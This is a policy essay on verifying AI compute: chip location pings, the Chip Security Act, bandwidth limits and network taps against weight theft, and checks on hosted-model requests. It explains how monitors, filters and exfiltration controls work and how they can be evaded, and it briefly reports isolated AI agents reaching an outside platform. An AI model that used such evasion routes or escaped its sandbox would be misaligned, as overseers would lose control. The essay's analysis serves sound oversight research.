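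Customs records provide separate evidence of possible chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone.

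### Checking again after the sale

To strengthen the check at the point of sale, the US government now requires data centres in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia to get a licence before they can receive Nvidia chips. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that this requirement has disrupted the smuggling route through Southeast Asia, but that smugglers have started turning to Europe. When a check covers only some countries, smugglers can move their routes to others.

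US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker follows a shipment after the sale, but officials must choose which shipments to track, and a smuggler who finds the device can remove it.

A recurring check would instead establish where each chip is for as long as it is in use. GPS is the obvious tool, but it suits this job badly. Satellite signals often don't get through data-centre walls, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS, a think tank that works on AI policy, favours measuring how quickly the chip answers a message. Others call this ping-based location verification. It works roughly like this:

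1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

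**maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100**

If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds, and in practice more, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

The owner of a chip can add delay but can't remove it. The owner can therefore make a chip in Singapore appear to be as far away as Shenzhen, but can't do what a smuggler would want, which is to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. For the same reason, the landmark can send many pings and use only the fastest reply. Congestion may slow most replies, but one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby.

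The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to ordinary fibre, and radio signals travel about 50% faster. Even if a smuggler built a radio link all the way from Singapore to Shenzhen, the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds, so a 3-millisecond reply would still rule out Shenzhen. IAPS also points out that a smuggler could use "dark fibre", private cable that avoids the delays of the public internet, to beat a system that converts time into distance using typical internet speeds. The landmark should therefore calculate distance using the fastest physically possible speed, even though this gives a less precise location.

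A ping is too imprecise to confirm an address, since the area within 300 km of Singapore includes much of southern Malaysia and part of Sumatra. But it can still show that a chip isn't in China. The nearest large part of China is the island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply in less than about 20 milliseconds would be enough. This is much harder to show for a chip in northern Vietnam. A data centre 200 km from the Chinese border would have to reply within two milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily take that long.

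A slow reply leaves a chip's location uncertain. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be anywhere within 4,000 km. It could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a bad connection. More landmarks narrow the possibilities, because the chip has to lie within the circles around all of them. Good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 landmarks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), and the operator could rent servers from cloud providers instead of building them.

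### Why the chip needs a secret key

Without the key, a smuggler could ship the chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in its place. The landmark would receive a reply in 3 milliseconds and wrongly record that the chip was still in Singapore.

The key prevents this because only the chip can produce the right signature. The computer in Singapore would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which takes at least 26 milliseconds. It can't collect signatures in advance because the landmark's numbers can't be predicted.

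So the method depends on the key staying inside the chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia stores the key on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. But a smuggler can work on a stolen chip for as long as necessary, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might succeed. This would be worse than having no check, because a copied key in Singapore would make a chip in Shenzhen appear to still be in Singapore. If every chip has its own key, though, the smuggler has to repeat the extraction for each one, which could make it uneconomic for large shipments.

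Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. It is much harder to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips when some are held by people trying to pass them off as other chips.

### Pings compared with inspections

The most thorough comparison of the options is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They looked at five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

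Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. The ranking therefore looks robust to the assumptions they varied, but all the scenarios share the same basic model, so running more of them doesn't account for anything that model leaves out.

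CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS earlier estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That estimate may be realistic for the servers and software, but it probably doesn't include much investigation of chips that fail the check.

A failed ping is only a lead, and someone still has to find out what happened to the chip. CSET therefore recommends pings as the routine check and inspections as the follow-up. It expects pings to generate leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading the checks, but its researchers think the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

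One shortcoming is that a ping shows roughly where a chip is but not where it is supposed to be, which can change each time someone resells it. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after resales. This could be the chip designers, a trusted third party or BIS, the US export-control agency. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip designer that ran them would be looking for evidence against its own customers.

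Pings also reveal little about a chip in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the company that received the servers couldn't have stored or used so many and passed most on. Chips diverted like this might never answer a ping from their declared location, so the system would have to treat a missing first reply as a warning.

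### What happens when a chip doesn't answer

A smuggler doesn't need to fake a reply if nothing happens when the chip stops replying. Once the chip is in Shenzhen, its new owner can disconnect it from the landmarks, and it will train models as well as before.

IAPS compares location verification to the way mobile networks deal with stolen phones. Each phone sends the network an identification number, and the network can refuse to register a phone that has been reported stolen. This works because a phone without a network is nearly useless. Google's check on its production software works for the same reason, since a program without a certificate can't get the data it needs. An AI chip, however, needs electricity, cooling and the other machines in its data centre, and it can get all of these without answering a location check. Answering is therefore compulsory only if someone imposes a consequence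 for failing to respond.

The mildest consequence is an inspection, which honest owners have little reason to fear. Suppose exported chips are in 1,000 data centres, and in one month 30 of these stop responding because of network faults and five because the owner has sold the chips to smugglers. Inspectors who visited all 35 would uncover a sale to smugglers on one visit in seven. If owners first had a few weeks to fix faults, and 25 of the 30 did so, only ten sites would remain, and the owners of half of them would be guilty. But the delay would also give those five owners time to prepare.

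In testimony to Congress, Allen described smugglers who deceived inspectors after hearing that a visit was coming. Inspectors should therefore give little or no notice, which may be difficult in a foreign country whose government has to agree to the inspection.

The chip designer could also withhold software updates and technical support from chips that don't respond. This would be a nuisance for a large data centre, but old software keeps working, and a determined owner might get updates from another customer.

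Refusing future sales is probably a stronger threat to a real cloud company, which will want the next generation of chips. It does little to deter a front company set up for a single deal, so it makes sense to hold the server manufacturer or distributor responsible as well. They want to stay in business and can choose their customers.

The strongest consequence would be disabling the chip. IAPS discusses "region locking", where a chip shuts down or slows down if nobody can verify its location. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, plans to introduce a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Under the bill, the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. That would turn a recording check into a blocking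 check, but it would also give someone the power to shut down other people's computers.

Some legitimate data centres are cut off from the internet for security, so they can't answer pings. The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal on tracking, would allow on-site audits instead, according to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill. This exception is sensible, but smugglers would have a reason to claim it, so the audits would need to be at least as strict as the pings they replace.

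### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version a few days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). That text would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

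The text allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site, so pings aren't required. The Commerce Department decides which mechanisms to accept. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable, which would give smugglers time to move the evidence. This seems right, given what Allen reported, but the quoted text doesn't stop the department from requiring surprise visits.

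The most important change from the original bill is to the duty to report. The 2025 version required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A chip that had stopped responding might not have counted as such evidence. The committee's version requires a report to BIS if, after a reasonable time for checking and repairs, the mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The company therefore can't avoid reporting an unresponsive chip by choosing not to investigate. This rule resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, except that an unconfirmed chip leads to a report and keeps running.

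In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

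The public evidence on the basic technology is better. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, which could indicate what country the chips are in. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that adding pings would need only a firmware update and probably not much work. But Nvidia's tool is for customers who want to know where their chips are, so it doesn't have to withstand attempts to hide them. The industry's objection is weak if it means that chips can't answer pings, but much stronger if it means that nobody has tested the system against smugglers at scale.

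Another objection is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location ping would look the same in both cases, so tracking has to be combined with the checks on cloud customers. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Tracking would address only the smuggled chips.

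Critics also worry that tracking could reduce sales. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if the goal is to preserve American leadership in AI. Foreign buyers who dislike it might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters reply that tracking could increase sales, because the US government might allow exports to countries where it currently fears smuggling. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how good the Chinese alternatives are.

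On December 8, 2026, congressional negotiators released the annual defence bill, which included the Chip Security Act. They may have changed some of the committee's wording. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

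If the bill passes with the committee's deadlines, the first requirements could come as late as December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, since the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025, so another year at that pace would outweigh much of the early enforcement. BIS would also have to follow up on the new reports. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would still leave it short of resources.

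## Recording the data that leaves a data centre

Location checks can show roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. The data that leaves the building gives more information about that. A company that trains a model in one data centre has to move the weights out before it can run the model anywhere else, and a company that sells access to a model has to send the answers to its customers. Both kinds of traffic normally leave through the same few fibre-optic cables. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that someone who monitors the cables at the edge of the building can ignore the networks between the data centre and its users, which can be enormously complex.

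The outbound link is therefore a plausible chokepoint for large results, but a much weaker one for short results. The weights of a large model might take up a terabyte (TB), or 10¹² bytes, whereas the outcome of an experiment might fit in a few lines. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) write in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that trying to stop all secret communication is probably futile.

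An overseer could inspect the content of the data leaving a data centre, limit its volume, or make the operator commit to a complete record that someone can examine later. These checks need different equipment and detect different things.

### Inspecting the content

A content check tests whether a particular piece of data should be leaving. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies this to a model's answers, checking whether the model would really have produced the outgoing text. Monitoring users' requests is a separate measure, which is meant to detect misuse of a model rather than theft of it. The same paper recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which a message can leave the server only if it matches a request that came in. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from published results that checking a model's answers in this way would slow theft of the model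 through those answers more than 200-fold.

A developer can record its own outgoing traffic fairly easily. An outside inspector who recorded it would see customers' conversations and the developer's trade secrets. Few companies would accept that, and no government would accept it from a rival government.

Encryption can also make monitoring harder. Cankaya thinks traffic at the edge of a data centre is often unencrypted, because providers tend to remove the encryption at sites closer to the user. The *Fingerprinting* paper describes traffic that typically stays encrypted until it reaches a gateway inside the building, so its design puts the monitoring device behind that gateway. An inspector would have to check which description fits each site.

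### Limiting the volume

A limit on the volume of data leaving a data centre works even if nobody understands the data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever attack they used.

The time a thief needs is simple to work out:

**seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second**

A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, fast enough to send a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) in 80 seconds. Nobody can organise a response in that time. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes a little over nine days, which is long enough to respond if someone is watching and is willing to cut the connection.

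Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as part of more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others follow common practice, but the company called this one experimental. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the secure computing environments that hold model weights, so the large size of the weights makes them harder to steal. Anthropic said in its announcement that security systems can block outbound traffic that looks unusual.

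The company expected the limits to eventually become so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to move the weights out unnoticed. In May 2025 it still called the limits preliminary, and it didn't say how low they were. *Verifying LLM Inference* cites them as an example of a strong guarantee, but Anthropic didn't claim that much.

Anthropic also reported that to set the limits, it had to find out how data was flowing out of its internal systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Early on, this benefit may have been more useful than the limits themselves.

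Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as remaining work. It didn't say whether any of these applied to outbound traffic, but exceptions matter more here than for most checks because a thief needs only one fast path. A single exempt 100-gigabit link would cut the time needed to copy the weights back to 80 seconds. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. The protections as a whole were aimed at criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Anthropic explicitly excluded state hackers who target the company specifically, and insiders with regular access to the weights.

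Customers also need a lot of bandwidth, which is the harder problem. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs answering users' questions produces about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. When a service sends each token separately, each one takes about 250 bytes, including formatting. That comes to 0.77 gigabits per second for the group, or about 600 gigabits per second for a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. A limit high enough to allow this traffic would also let a terabyte out in 13 seconds.

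So a single limit on the data leaving the whole building is nearly useless if the building serves customers at this scale. The developer has to either set separate, much lower limits on the machines that store weights and don't serve customers, or shrink the customer traffic.

The traffic could be made much smaller. A model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so a token carries at most 18 bits, and nearly all of the 250 bytes is packaging. Removing the packaging would cut the traffic by a factor of about 100. At the resulting limit, a terabyte could still leave in less than half an hour, but ordinary language can be compressed much further, while model weights generally can't. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable ones would only answer questions from a weaker "gateway" model, within a tight budget of bits, and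 the gateway would write the full text for the user. That might protect the weights very well, but it would presumably make the service worse for some users, and the paper acknowledges that strict limits can harm legitimate customers.

### A record the operator can't rewrite

The *Fingerprinting* paper addresses a different case, in which two governments agree not to run certain kinds of AI training but don't trust each other. The operator of a data centre may then itself be hiding something, so its own bandwidth limits and logs prove little, as do the records of developers that own their machines.

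Cankaya and colleagues propose to provide this assurance with hashes, the short fingerprints that Google and the certificate logs also rely on. The scheme works roughly like this:

1. The operator and the inspector put network taps, devices that copy traffic as it passes, on every link between the data centre and the outside world.
2. A device attached to the taps computes a hash of each message, or of an agreed batch of messages.
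3. The device sends the hashes to the inspector, and both sides note the time.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them.
6. The operator loads that data into a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and reruns the computation that supposedly produced it.

The inspector never sees the plain data. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains, the facility discloses only what both sides agreed on in advance. But the operator can't falsify past traffic, because the hash of the false version wouldn't match the recorded one.

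This check is meant to record all the data that leaves the data centre. By the time a challenge fails, the data may have left weeks earlier.

The operator might also fear that the device is passing trade secrets to the inspector, and the inspector might fear that the operator has tampered with it. Cankaya and colleagues address both concerns with passive optical splitters, simple components that divert part of the light in a fibre into a second fibre. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, which is useful because nobody has a convincing way to prove to a hostile government that a complicated chip contains no hidden functions.

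The device also standardises the technical details attached to each message so that they can't carry extra information. Some of these details have to be random for the network to stay secure, and whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send signals. So each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the device combines the two.

Batches can be too small or too large. Nobody can reverse a hash, but an inspector could guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether it matches. If each hash covered only one token and no unpredictable data, the inspector would have to try only 200,000 possibilities. Batches of 100 messages would solve this problem, but very large batches create another, because the secure facility has to reproduce a whole batch to check one hash. If a single hash covered a month's traffic, one challenge would mean repeating a month of computation.

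### How many records to challenge

Rerunning everything would take about as much computing power as the original work, so the inspector has to sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector challenges *k* of them at random, then:

**chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If a fraction p of the records is false, each challenge misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and all k challenges miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records and the inspector makes 3,200 challenges. The chance that every challenge misses is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of detecting the misreporting.

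An inspector needs about 3,200 challenges whether the site has produced a million records or a trillion, because the formula doesn't include the total number of records. This makes the idea practical for a large data centre.

The chance of detection depends heavily on the fraction p, though. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs, serving customers at full capacity, would send out about 1.26 million TB a year. One terabyte of weights is less than a millionth of that. If the inspector spread 3,200 random challenges over the year's records, the chance of hitting any part of that terabyte would be about 0.25%, and raising it to 96% would take roughly four million challenges. Random sampling is therefore a good way to catch an operator that runs an undeclared service for months, but a poor way to catch a single transfer of a model's weights, which a volume limit handles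 much better.

The 96% figure also assumes that a challenge always exposes a false record. If the secure facility recognised only half of the false records it examined, the chance of detection would fall to 80%. An operator that says it has lost the data also has to fail the challenge, or operators could hide false records by claiming to have lost the data. This rule is another example of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. It would penalise honest operators whose disks break, so an agreement would probably need to allow for a small rate of genuine losses.

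### What the scheme takes for granted

The taps have to be on the only path by which data can leave the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone physically monitors the site to ensure this, and they don't try to solve that problem themselves. This is a big assumption, because the operator controls the building and may have had years to prepare it. Even an honest operator can be wrong about what its network allows, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when its supposedly isolated agents reached an outside platform.

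The secure facility must also be able to replay the computation, running the same model on the same input and getting the same output. Tiny rounding differences between runs can prevent this by changing which token a model picks. Results are already identical, bit for bit, when the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests are all the same, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published code meant to make this practical for a large commercial model. Without exact replay, an inspector has to tolerate small mismatches. The paper estimates that, in the worst case, this tolerance would leave up to 40 megabits per second unaccounted for at a site with 200,000 GPUs, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. The paper describes this as by far the largest gap left in the traffic that passes through the device.

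Storage is a relatively small obstacle. The 1.26 million TB would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 TB each. At €500 per drive, they would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. This figure covers a single copy and excludes the machines needed to run the drives. However, much of the data is repeated formatting that an operator could compress or reconstruct, so the real cost could well be lower.

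The law may be a bigger problem than the cost. The operator would have to keep a full copy of its customers' conversations for as long as the inspector might ask for them, and many customers want their data deleted. Cankaya notes only that retention rules will vary from case to case. A year's worth of private conversations would also tempt thieves.

A tap that intercepts and forwards traffic can also interrupt it if the tap fails. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs might earn $100,000 a day, so an operator with a broken tap would lose money quickly and would want permission to route around it. Spare taps would be much better than an emergency bypass, because a bypass would leave the record incomplete.

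### What happens inside

Taps on the outbound link catch results leaving the data centre, but they don't detect the computation inside it. A company could therefore train a forbidden model and keep the weights in the data centre without sending anything that a challenge would expose.

Cankaya and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that if replay confirms the declared work took place, and that work would have kept the machines busy, there was little capacity left for anything else. This is convincing for a data centre that runs close to its limit, but much less so for one with a third of its chips idle on a typical night. An inspector there would need an independent way to tell idle chips from busy ones.

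Taps inside the data centre could record the traffic between chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), links between servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, and modifying the equipment there looks feasible though challenging. Individual chips' connections to their memory and to each other carry terabytes per second and would be very difficult to tap. Cankaya estimates that taps on the optical links between chips would cost between 0.2% and 1.5% of the cost of the whole data centre, compared with less than 0.01% for the outbound links, and expects the inspector to record only random samples. Many connections inside a rack are copper, which a simple splitter can't divide, so tapping them would require help from the equipment makers and at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

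Another way to find out what a chip is doing is to measure the electric current it draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current with an external coil. He fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity (idling and inference) and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

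Kimpson tested the method against deliberate disguises, so the evidence for it is better than the evidence for cloud providers' workload classifiers. But the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a low rate for one chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips with a monitor each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off thousands of monitors together, so an inspector could presumably ignore isolated alarms. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work at the start. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording causes constant, obvious alarms, while a corrupted one can make the monitor miss training without any sign of trouble.

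### Whether anyone has built it

Nobody appears to have built the full outbound recording system. Cankaya and colleagues call their proposal "conceptual for now". Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than one ordinary link at the edge of a data centre.

The individual components of such a recording system are more mature than the complete system. The German stock exchange uses dozens of devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Some of its traders try to hide what they are doing, and regulators require complete records. Researchers have also built equipment that standardises traffic at 100 gigabits per second. These precedents are good evidence that the hardware can be fast enough, but weaker evidence about security. The exchange owns its building and controls its own taps, whereas an inspector would be working in a data centre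 owned by someone else, possibly a hostile state.

The devices should also be cheap. Cankaya estimates $885,000 for enough hardware to handle 60 terabits per second, 100 times the customer traffic of a 200,000-GPU site, and compares this with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The estimate leaves out the secure facility for replay, and the guards, cameras and inspections that would ensure no data leaves by an untapped route. Those will probably cost far more than the taps.

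The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system for replay, which recomputes declared work, according to its own *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged on December 1 in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools for verification weren't ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, he writes, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that the centres stayed shut.

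## Checks at model release and model access

Network taps record what leaves a data centre, but they don't show who asked for it. A company that hosts a model can find out more, because its customers have to send every request through its servers. A government can also set a check earlier, when a developer releases a model. Neither check covers the developer's own staff, who can use a new model for months before any customer sends a request.

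| Where the check runs | How often it runs | What never meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Once per model or version | Use inside the developer, and models it never releases |
| Each request to a hosted model | Every time a customer uses the model | Copies running on other people's machines |
| First use inside the developer | Once per model or version | Whatever the model does during training |

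A model can become more capable after it passes a release check, even without retraining. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how users get more out of a finished model by sampling many answers, letting it reason for longer, or giving it tools and memory. Pre-release testers may not have tried those combinations. Checks on each request can respond to how people are using the model now, so they are useful even after a good release check.

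### What happens to a request

The details differ between providers, but a request to a hosted model goes through something like this:

1. The request carries a key that belongs to a customer's account. The server looks up the account and which models it may use.
2. The server compares the account's recent use with its limit. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed its smallest paying customers 50 requests a minute and much larger ones 4,000.
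3. A separate program, called a classifier, may inspect the request for signs of misuse.
4. The model writes an answer, or refuses to.
5. A filter may inspect the answer and block it.
6. The server records how much text went in and out, and may keep the conversation for a while.

If the provider finds abuse, it can slow the account down, suspend it or close it.

How long the provider keeps conversations affects how much misuse it can investigate later. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but customers can apply to have their content left out or to have nothing kept. Anthropic required 30 days of retention for its Fable 5 model so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and admitted that this hurt it with customers.

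These checks identify accounts better than they identify the people using them. According to Ansari, the providers verify who holds an account and can trace requests to it, but this verification is weaker than the know-your-customer checks that banks run. Someone can also spread suspicious requests over many accounts so that no single account stands out.

The word "filter" also covers very different arrangements. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers, so every customer's request passes through them. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but customers have to call it separately, before or after querying the model. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and Google lets customers set the blocking threshold for four categories of harm but also runs some filters they can't change. Ansari counts all four as the same mechanism. But customers can avoid OpenAI's moderation service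 by not calling it, although OpenAI still has its own abuse monitoring. A regulator that required "output filtering" without saying where the filter has to run could end up with an optional check.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who can fine-tune them may be able to remove it, as research that Ansari cites has shown. A classifier on the provider's server is a separate program and keeps running even if the weights are changed. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models should therefore rely mainly on checks outside the model.

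Requests sent to a model through a cloud platform may go through two sets of checks. For example, Google scans for suspected child sexual abuse material in images that its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic applies its own filtering.

### How much of this is ready

Ansari collected twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI models while they are in use, including the ones above, and rated how ready each was on a four-point scale. Fifteen got the top rating, which means at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. Ansari expected two more to be feasible within two to three years and thought another two needed perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari rated the last, monitoring the energy each request uses, as speculative.

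The top rating gives little indication of whether a regulator could rely on the mechanism. Most of the fifteen mechanisms exist because providers need them for billing, managing capacity or preventing abuse. The missing ones are mostly ways to prove to an outsider which model produced an answer, for instance by running the model in a sealed part of the hardware that signs a statement of what it ran. Outsiders who don't trust the provider would need this proof most.

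Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against different opponents. The numbers below show how many of the twenty were adequate:

| Opponent | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer sending requests | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| An organisation running the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Seventeen mechanisms were inadequate and three were partly effective against a state that runs a copy of the model's weights on its own machines. This is because the state sends nothing through the provider's servers, so the provider has nothing to log or refuse.

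Even the three partial ratings look generous to me. Ansari gives one to limits on the number of requests, reasoning that an organisation still has to go through a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. But an intelligence service running a model for its own analysts doesn't need to operate at that scale.

The method has some weaknesses. Ansari gave all the ratings alone, choosing the more cautious of two scores when in doubt. The evidence was documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which Ansari searched by keyword instead of reading in full. The selection also favoured mechanisms that companies already offer. Ansari dropped two candidates because no provider offered them, and including them would have lowered the share of mechanisms with the top rating from 75% to 68%.

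To test reliability, an engineer who hadn't worked on the paper rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, without seeing Ansari's scores. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two, where the engineer was more cautious. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, of 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven items, changing one rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13, so the test is at best weak evidence that the scores are reliable.

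The engineer rated only readiness, so nobody has checked whether the scores hold against different opponents. I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between, say, nine mechanisms and thirteen. The zero is more believable because it follows from where the checks are.

### Government access before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to design a voluntary framework for the release of very capable models. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the following arrangement:

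1. Officials develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
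4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The test covers only hacking, so a model that is bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify. The order also gives the government access but no power to refuse a release.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though some press reports described the period as a review before release to the public. The order doesn't define these partners. It also doesn't specify how long their early access lasts or when anyone else can use the model, so public release could come much later than 30 days, or never.

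### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government turned to export-control law. Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees.

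Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this was necessary to ensure compliance, which suggests that the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign. A provider can sort users by nationality only if it has collected that information. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish nationality.

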